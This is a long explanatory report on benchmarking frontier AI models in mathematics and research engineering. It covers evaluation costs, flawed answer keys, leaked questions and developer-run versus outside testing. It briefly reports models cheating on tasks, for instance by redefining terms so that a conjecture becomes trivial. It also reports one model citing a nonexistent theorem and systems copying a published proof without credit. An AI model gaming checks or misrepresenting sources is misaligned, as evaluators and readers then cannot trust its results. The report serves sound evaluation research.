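A developer can often raise its score by letting the model work longer or try more often. ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 with six samples per task and again with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computing power, according to its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In a later comparison, the preview's low setting scored 75.7% on the first ARC test at about $200 a task, while another version, o3 at high effort, scored 60.8% at 50 cents a task, about 1/400 of the cost. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* calls scores published without costs "marketing, not science" and argues that developers should always report cost beside accuracy.

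More effort does not always cost more, though. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest effort setting and 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning switched off, probably because a model that plans well wastes fewer moves. At low effort it scored 17.5%, worse than with no reasoning, but this may be partly chance because ARC Prize publishes only one run per setting. With the Provider Adapter, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting, so the harness mattered much more than the effort.

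Fowler and colleagues tried to measure how much a single run of a single model leaves out. They collected ten answers from each of 21 models to every question in 16 benchmarks. A perfect selector that chose the best model for each question would have made an average of 54% fewer errors than the top model on each benchmark. If it had also chosen the best of several answers, it would have made 82% fewer.

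The 54% figure weights nearly solved tests as heavily as hard ones. On one set of Python exercises, errors fell from 2.6% to 0.5%, a reduction of about 80%, but on the much harder Terminal-Bench 2.0, accuracy rose only from 40.8% to 49.0%. Average accuracy across all the tests rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, a 36% reduction in errors.

The 82% figure also assumes a judge that always recognises the right answer and takes no time or money to use. That is nearly true for some work. For example, a programmer can run tests on ten versions of a program and keep the one that passes. But a doctor with ten conflicting diagnoses has no such judge, so the single-run score is closer to the accuracy the doctor would get.

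Picking the best of many results tends to overstate performance, a bias that Fowler and colleagues corrected for. If *L* equally good models each answer a question *G* times, luck alone will raise the highest average above the models' true average by roughly *σ*√(2 ln *L*/*G*), where *σ* is the standard deviation of a single result. The effect inflated uncorrected accuracy estimates by as much as 8.7%. A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result benefits from the same kind of luck.

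### Faulty questions

FrontierMath contained errors despite expert review. Epoch had second reviewers check a random sample and estimated that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%.

Errors in questions or answer keys can make a capable model look weak, because it may be marked wrong for a correct answer. One public sample problem had an error in its wording, and several models had correctly answered the question as written, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In October 2025, Epoch concluded that the models then available could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. Models probably failed some of the remaining problems only because the questions or answer keys were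 wrong.

The errors affected rankings less than scores. Digital Applied (2026), citing Epoch, reports that all scores rose in the corrected version while the order of the models stayed similar. This makes sense if wrong answer keys penalised every strong model about equally. Because the correction itself raised scores, the difference between a score on the old version and one on the new should not be treated as progress.

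### Leaked questions

FrontierMath guards against contamination mainly by keeping its questions secret, but a tester has to send the questions to a developer's computers to run its model. ARC Prize therefore requires developers to agree not to retain any data from its tests. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to keep data, so ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests rather than hand over private questions. ARC Prize's results now include Fable 5's scores on the two older ARC tests, but not on ARC-AGI-3.

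Agreements cannot rule out every leak, so ARC Prize also compares scores on public and private tasks over time. Developers can train on the public tasks, and a model trained on them should score relatively better on those tasks. If that advantage shrinks, the private tasks may have leaked too. ARC Prize releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year so that models can be compared on fresh tasks. Developers can still train on thousands of similar puzzles, which may improve a model's score without improving its reasoning in general.

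### Tests by developers and tests by outsiders

Developers have good reasons to run tests themselves, because they can test a model before its release and know which settings it needs. When OpenAI complained about ARC-AGI-3, it identified a real weakness in an outside test, and ARC Prize later added the second harness. But a developer also chooses which results to publish and which rivals to include.

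Self-published figures can also change without much notice. *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launch announcement and found five altered metrics, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back again, and the listed FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%.

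Those two percentages match 36 and 32 correct answers on Tier 4's 41 private problems. Sampling error could explain Astra's lead, at 98%, over a score of 87.8%, but not over a score of 78%. A reader who saw only one version of the announcement could not have known that the conclusion depended on four problems.

Outside testers reduce this problem by using the same published procedure for every developer. Epoch publishes logs of models' attempts at FrontierMath's public problems, and ARC Prize publishes its testing code and replays of ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize also commits to release its results within 30 days of a model's public release, even if the developer dislikes them.

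Evaluators are not fully independent, partly because testing is expensive. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every GPT-6 Astra run it published for ARC-AGI-3 cost more than $17,000. The foundation accepts donations and free computing credits from AI developers, though it discloses them and says donors have no influence over tests and no access to private tasks. Epoch's arrangement with OpenAI is a bigger problem for comparing developers, because OpenAI has seen some of the questions and its competitors have not.

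## Unsolved problems and announced discoveries

The best models score near full marks on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 4, so evaluators have turned to unsolved problems. A model can't have memorised the answer to such a problem, and a correct solution is new mathematics. A fixed list of open problems can also show how often AI succeeds. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* notes that AI had made major contributions to mathematics by July 2026, but that nobody could tell how common such results were among problems of real interest.

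Answers to unsolved problems are hard to mark because there is no answer key. Evaluators can ask for an object that a program can test, require a proof that a computer can verify, or recruit experts to check a proof.

### Objects that a program can test

FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch AI benchmark, consists of problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetry, called the Mathieu group M23. Mathematicians believe such a polynomial exists but have never found one, and a program could test a candidate quickly. Other problems need a construction that works for every whole number, which no program can confirm case by case. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that for these problems, the model submits an algorithm, and a program runs it on numbers for which nobody has found a construction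 and which are too large for brute-force search. Passing this test is strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, but does not prove it.

Mathematicians rate each problem's importance before any model solves it. The lowest tier, Moderately Interesting, is for problems at least ten years old that two or more teams have worked on. A solution in the Breakthrough tier would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. Epoch also listed in advance the reasons it might discount a solution, such as if most of it followed from an old result, or if a company used a month of supercomputer time on a search that needed little insight.

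The main weakness is that a program can confirm that an object works but can't prove that none exists. If none exists, every model fails the problem. Epoch AI guesses that this or a similar obstacle makes 10% to 40% of the problems unsolvable. The checking programs can also be faulty, and Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs might have missed correct solutions. Most open questions in mathematics require a proof rather than an object, so they don't fit the format.

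The benchmark is also poor at ranking developers, because Epoch retires each problem once someone solves it and publishes no percentage scores. The first solution came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which two outside users had prompted with a 2019 conjecture rated "Moderately Interesting". But when Epoch ran the same problem in its own harness, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each solved it at least some of the time, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. OpenAI had an advantage in later attempts because, as of July, it was the only organisation that had bought access to the checking programs, though Epoch offers them to anyone.

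### Proofs that a computer can verify

In September 2026, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Erdős, which uses Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The problems come from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues questions posed or popularised by Paul Erdős. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 1,217 problems on the site, of which 652 were still open.

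The open problems vary greatly in difficulty, and some that AI had solved were obscure questions that well-known techniques could solve. Bloom therefore chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially hard and interesting. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

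A model must prove or disprove each conjecture. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can use Lean, algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program then checks that the model has proved exactly the statement Epoch set, without extra assumptions. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that this check stops a model from cheating, for example by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial.

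Epoch tested five models at launch. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none, as did Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Astra disproved problem 74, about colouring infinite networks, in 15 hours for $218. It proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, in 16 hours for $247.

A lead of two problems to none could easily be luck. If two equally good models had solved two problems between them, with no overlap, one of them would have got both half the time. But Epoch also ran Astra on the same problems again, with larger budgets and varying setups:

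| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300. The other four models each failed on both, which would be unlikely for a model as reliable as Astra. Astra's lead on these two problems is therefore probably real, at least when the proof has to be in Lean.

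The score depends on the budget. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. In the same run, Astra disproved problem 1 for $405, but Epoch did not count this because it exceeded the $300 limit. With a $500 limit, Astra would have scored 4%.

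Problem 1 was also the most historic of the five. It concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

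More spending produced more solutions, but the average cost per solution rose. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems produced no solutions.

Requiring proofs in Lean makes the marking reliable, but a model that finds a correct argument can still fail to translate it into Lean. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, dated May 2026 in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took 18 pages. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. Fable 5.1's score of 0% therefore doesn't show that it had no good ideas. Heavy training on Lean may also raise a model's score without otherwise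 improving its mathematics. The list reflects one mathematician's tastes, and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through a mass release of proofs by OpenAI that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Solutions from outside the official runs don't count towards any model's score, but they may contaminate the training data of later models. Epoch can deal with this by comparing those models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended.

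### Proofs that experts read

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests models on problems that its contributors have already solved with short, unpublished proofs. Models can't look up the answers, and the organisers know that every problem is solvable and roughly how hard it is.

The project's first round, in February 2026, was an informal trial. Anyone could take part, and the organisers neither checked how much humans had helped nor graded the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company tried an unreleased model on all ten problems. For the second round, the organisers ran every test themselves and accepted only systems built on public models.

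Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report the results. Four systems each had 24 hours for ten problems, without human help. Thirty experts reviewed the 39 anonymous submissions, with two or three experts on each. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. The editors' decisions for each system were as follows:

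| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich, Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | about $1,014 |

ProofCouncil submitted only nine answers because of errors in OpenAI's API. It would probably have passed the tenth too, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem alone. This may be why *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best result as "six or seven". UCLA's harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at 41 times the cost.

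The table is weak evidence that OpenAI was ahead of Google. Technical faults corrupted part of Momus's run. The organisers had also screened out easy problems by testing the candidates on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of those models had solved any of the final ten. They left GPT-5.5 Pro out of the screening because OpenAI didn't offer it without keeping the data. The selection may therefore have favoured systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro, although the screening did include less powerful versions of GPT-5.5.

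Expert readers can judge more than whether a proof is correct. On a problem about equations with random noise, they found that ProofCouncil's proof was new and that one step was stronger than in the human version. On another problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper for a theorem that the paper did not contain and that was essentially the statement to be proved. Lean would also have rejected that answer. But Lean would not have detected that three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, in some cases copying even his labels without crediting him. The experts passed these answers because the organisers had told them not to fail correct mathematics for poor citations.

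This kind of grading takes a lot of work, and experts must repeat it for every new system. They can also disagree, as they did over whether one ProofCouncil answer deserved rejection or major revisions. With only ten problems, a single decision moves a system's score by 10 points.

In the third round, in October, ProofCouncil passed nine of ten problems for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra alone passed seven for $36, according to First Proof (2026). Every answer from a system built on Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 contained major errors, and the reviewers judged the system generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That would put Kimi K3 at least nine months behind in research mathematics. In May, Epoch had measured a lag of about four months for open-weight models on general benchmarks. However, the Kimi K3 result comes from one outside team's harness, so it is weak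 evidence about Moonshot AI and no evidence about DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Anthropic took part with its own harness, Siege, but First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists Siege's base model as Claude Opus 5.5 rather than the more powerful Fable. So even this round did not compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models.

### What an announced discovery shows

The most impressive results have come from developers' own experiments. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, said in a 2026 lecture that most evidence of this kind had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom list four shortcomings from his lecture: developers announce successes but not failures, often don't disclose the cost, and leave it unclear how much humans helped or how much of the solution was already in the literature. To these they add that nobody tests different models on the same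 problems.

Two earlier OpenAI announcements show why these details matter. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. In August 2026, OpenAI published "a selection of ten results" by an early version of Astra. It said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) read the figure as a cost per problem and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many attempts failed.

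On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. This time it also disclosed how many problems the model had tried, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports as about 4,000. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. OpenAI claimed full solutions to about 234 of the 372 (63%), or about 6% of those tried. Disclosing the number of attempts removes much of the reporting bias, but the success rate still depends on how hard the 4,000 problems were. Bloom's list is a useful check because he chose it before the release, without knowing which problems the model would solve.

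OpenAI only partly disclosed the cost. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. This average excludes failed attempts. If those took equally long, OpenAI used about 32 hours for each problem on which it made progress. The average also hides large differences. One of the most important results, on the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took far more computing.

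The model seems to have received little human guidance. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI said most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders have to take its word for the rest.

Contamination is harder to judge, because most human mathematics also builds on published ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer found that two of the solutions, to very different problems, used a technique from his own work. He called them "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Applying a known technique to a problem where nobody had thought to use it is ordinary research, unlike GPT-5's finding solutions that already existed.

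The release doesn't compare OpenAI's model with other developers' models. Nobody has published results for Claude or Gemini on the same 4,000 problems, and outsiders couldn't run OpenAI's model. The release proves that OpenAI had a very strong mathematical model, but not that its competitors lacked one.

Readers also need to know whether the proofs are correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported, and repaired 14 others. By 10 October, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. In November, the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, put the share of papers with checkable proof code at about 45%. Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but people have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, which nobody had done when Leech and colleagues wrote.

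The other papers need expert readers. First Proof used 30 experts to grade 39 submissions of at most 12 pages. Grading all 722 manuscripts would take more than 18 rounds of that size, and the manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis is 199 pages long.

### When two developers solve the same problem

Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. With *n* variables, trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but under the hypothesis every method would need at least 2 to the power *cn* steps, for some fixed number *c* above zero. Both companies' models found methods that, for every *c*, take fewer steps than this once *n* is large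 enough. The result does not settle whether P equals NP, the more famous question of whether 3-SAT has a truly fast solution.

OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, with a proof checked in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, so the model could not have copied OpenAI's published proof. In the same month, both companies had unreleased models capable of a major discovery, so neither can have been far ahead on this kind of problem.

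The episode can't show which model was better, because the companies did not agree on a prompt or a budget, and one may have needed many more attempts than the other. Publication dates don't establish who was first either, since Anthropic had its algorithm at least ten days before OpenAI's release. Other developers may have failed, kept quiet or never tried. The problem may also have been easier than its reputation suggested, for the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

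The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, offers a less direct comparison. OpenAI's October release included a proof of a weaker version. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the full hypothesis on 20 November with internal Claude models. The full proof was the greater achievement, but it came six weeks after OpenAI's partial result. It is also weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone, because a person worked with the models.

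### Solving problems and understanding them

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, objected to the use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that the race to do so harms mathematics. In their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A famous problem usually matters because people expect to learn something from solving it. A model that produces a correct proof nobody can follow raises its benchmark score but may teach mathematicians very little.

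Adamczewski and Bloom write that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems but not to find them, and that finding the right question is often harder. Abouzaid and colleagues know of no concrete way to test whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Ranking developers by the number of problems solved could therefore place one above another whose AI is better at mathematical research.

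A proof that is hard to read can still be useful later. Aaronson (2026) argues in *The Mathocalypse* that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results, they could use them to do many new things, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the work rather than leave the understanding to AI models as well.

The objection is strongest against treating these results as a measure of progress in mathematics. Whether anyone finds a model's method enlightening matters a great deal to a university choosing a research assistant, but little to a government that wants to know whether a developer's models can break a widely used cipher. First Proof's third round scored exposition separately from correctness, and a third of the answers from ProofCouncil, the top system, got negative average marks for exposition.

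## Long tasks and research engineering

Much of the work of building a new AI model is engineering: writing programs, running experiments and finding out why they failed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how well models do this work by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. This measure, the **time horizon**, is one of the most quoted numbers in AI, but by the middle of 2026 the test behind it had become too easy for the best models.

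### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes nine, the task's length is three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the model then attempts the same tasks several times each, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people. A program marks each attempt pass or fail, and reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated.

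Longer tasks are usually harder for models too. METR describes the decline with a curve that gives the probability *p* of success on a task of length *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

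The following results are invented to show the fit. An imaginary model makes 20 attempts at each of five task lengths:

| Human time | Attempts passed | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 18 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 10 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| 32 hours | 2 | 10% | 1 to 9 |

The odds of success fall to a third each time the task length quadruples, so *β* is ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79. The curve crosses 50% at two hours, which is the model's time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). Here that is about 21 minutes, far less than two hours, because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer.

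A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their success rates also vary among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human testers came to each task without knowing the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An experienced employee might do the same work much faster.

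### Where the measure ran out

Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. Only five tasks in the suite would take a person 16 hours or more.

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A rough calculation shows why the interval was so wide. If five 16-hour tasks alone fixed the curve's position, and its slope matched the invented example, a model that solved two would get a horizon of 9.6 hours and one that solved three would get 26.7 hours. In practice, shorter tasks also constrain the curve, but results on them can't determine where a model that passes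 nearly all of them would start to fail. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already ran from 5 to 66 hours. It quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

Benchmarks can use longer tasks if a program can check the result. In MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark from April 2026, Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. Epoch believes this would take a human engineer weeks, according to a passage quoted in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. METR's time horizon for the same model was about 12 hours. These results are compatible because a time horizon averages over many kinds of task, and rebuilding an existing program may suit models unusually well. MirrorCode adds little to a comparison of developers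 until several companies' current models have tried the same programs.

### How much the analysis matters

METR has tested how far its numbers depend on its own choices. Most of the alternatives it tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons of recent models |
|---|---|
| Removing a term that made the curves too shallow | down by up to 20% |
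| Fitting other reasonable curves | down by up to 35% |
| Leaving out tasks whose text is public | down 40% for Opus 4.6, generally within 5–10% for others |
| Counting every task over 8 hours as 8 hours | down by 10–15% |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | down by perhaps 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

The first change corrects a mistake that METR fixed in March 2026. The others are judgement calls, and METR notes that the resulting estimates mostly stay within the published intervals. The METR author considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

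The curve also reacts strongly to failures on very easy tasks. If a model fails a task that the curve gives it a 99.9% chance of passing, the penalty in the fit is ten times as large as for failing a task with a 50% chance. The fitted curve flattens to reduce these penalties, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were strictly better.

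Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few optimisation problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so the drop is equivalent to three months' progress.

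Revising a task suite can alter the measured gap between developers. On METR's original suite, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had a time horizon 2.1 times as long as that of OpenAI's GPT-5. On the revised suite, it was 1.5 times as long, because GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and that of Opus 4.5 by only 11%. The two models' confidence intervals overlap widely on both suites, so the published horizons alone are weak evidence of a difference when the ratio is 1.5.

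*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, notes that METR's method ignores people who tried a task and failed. Counting them raises the time horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas most of METR's own adjustments lower them. A consistent error in the human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

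*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests the assumption that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Using 26 models, it finds that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters less for models with horizons of many hours, because the relationship is close to a straight line outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

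METR doesn't cover every model either. By the summer it still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. A developer may be missing only because METR hasn't evaluated its model yet, since one evaluation takes at least a week or two.

### How METR judges the newest models

In a summary published in November, METR (2026) gave a qualitative assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, calling it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results can be checked. METR relied mainly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a test in which the goal is to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It also used a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and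 development.

This kind of assessment has no 16-hour ceiling, but it is little use for ranking companies because it compares one Anthropic model with another, and some of the evidence came from Anthropic. Anthropic didn't pay for the evaluation, but it could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

In July, METR (2026) proposed an alternative that measures how much money people and AI agents need to reach a given result, rather than how long a task takes. The agent may achieve more for the money at small budgets, but if its progress slows, people will eventually become better value. The budget at which this happens is the agent's "expenditure horizon". METR very roughly estimates that each further 1% improvement on the NanoGPT speedrun costs $2,500 in human labour, so an agent that can still find such an improvement for $500 has not reached its horizon. Testers could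 compare developers by applying this method to all their models, though a result from one speedrun would be weak evidence about other kinds of research.

On 20 November, METR released a larger update with tasks much longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that progress on some of them is still exponential. It also mentions OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on work its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks. The difference may be very large. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) estimates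 that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure.

### Improving on published research code

*FrontierCS 2*, a benchmark released in October 2026, tests many developers' models on the same 48 engineering tasks, from 13 areas of computer science including databases, cryptography and robotics. Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built almost all of the tasks by taking the program released with a research paper and deleting the part that contained the paper's new idea. The agent (a model together with its harness) has to write a replacement that works better than the original.

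The deleted code is the human reference. An agent has five hours, during which it can submit changes and receive scores on a set of development tests. It then chooses a final version, and a separate program runs that version on tests the agent has never seen. To pass, that version must meet the target on every measure in every test. In one task, which concerns a method for generating video faster, the agent's version must take at least 4% less time to run than the human reference while keeping three measures of image quality within narrow limits.

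Agents have no internet access during the test, but their training data may include the papers or the code, some of which have been public for years. Copying the original from memory would help with a task like the video one, but it would not be enough to pass, because the task requires an improvement on the original.

Mang and colleagues tested 12 agents, once on each task, and ranked them on an index adapted from the ECI:

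| Rank | Model | Developer | Harness | Effort setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Claude Code | max |
| 2 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Codex | xhigh |
| 3 | GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | Codex | xhigh |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | Pi | high |
| 5 | GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | ZCode | max |
| 6 | Muse Wonder 1.0 | Meta | Muse Code | max |
| 7 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | DeepSeek Harness | max |
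| 8 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Kimi Code | high |
| 9 | Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | Qwen Code | high |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | Muse Code | high |
| 11 | GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | ZCode | max |
| 12 | Step 5 Preview | StepFun | Step Code | high |

Opus 5.5 passed 28 of its 48 runs (58%), and every other agent passed fewer than half, so it led by at least five tasks. With 48 tasks and success rates near 50%, two agents need to be about ten tasks apart to rule out chance at the usual 95% level, unless a task-by-task comparison shows a clearer pattern. Mang and colleagues also caution that their intervals separate only agents that are far apart on the index. Opus 5.5 was probably better than GPT-6 Astra at this work, but the ranking doesn't prove it.

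The conditions were also unequal. Most agents ran in their own developer's software, but Gemini ran in Pi, which is not a Google product. Google's service also refused two of Gemini's runs partway through, which counted as failures and lowered its score by up to four percentage points. Anthropic's position is impressive because Opus is its second tier and the benchmark didn't include Fable. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 finished four places above Muse Spark 1.3, so Spark is probably not Meta's best model for research engineering.

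The models' ranking depends on the budget per run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks first at very small budgets, although Mang and colleagues could establish only a lower bound on its costs. Opus 5.5 ranks first at the largest budgets. GPT-6.1 Sol passes fewer tasks than GPT-6 Astra but is far cheaper.

There were 16 tasks that no agent passed. Some of these may need a better idea than any model had, while others may leave little room to improve on the authors' code. On the video task, most agents' code ran faster than the authors' on every clip. GPT-6 Astra's videos were also better on average, but two of them did not meet the image-quality limits.

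The pass rate also doesn't reflect differences in originality. In one task, a client looks up an entry in a database without revealing to the server which entry it wants. The authors' system sends a correction value for every group of entries, even though the client needs only one. Muse Wonder replaced these values with two checksums, similar to those disk arrays use to recover lost data. No other passing agent shrank the messages by nearly as much. Yet GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a far smaller reduction, and Mang and colleagues noticed Muse Wonder's idea only when they read the code.

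### Choosing what to work on

FrontierCS 2 supplies a worthwhile problem and a way to measure success, both of which researchers have to choose themselves, often long before they know whether an idea will work.

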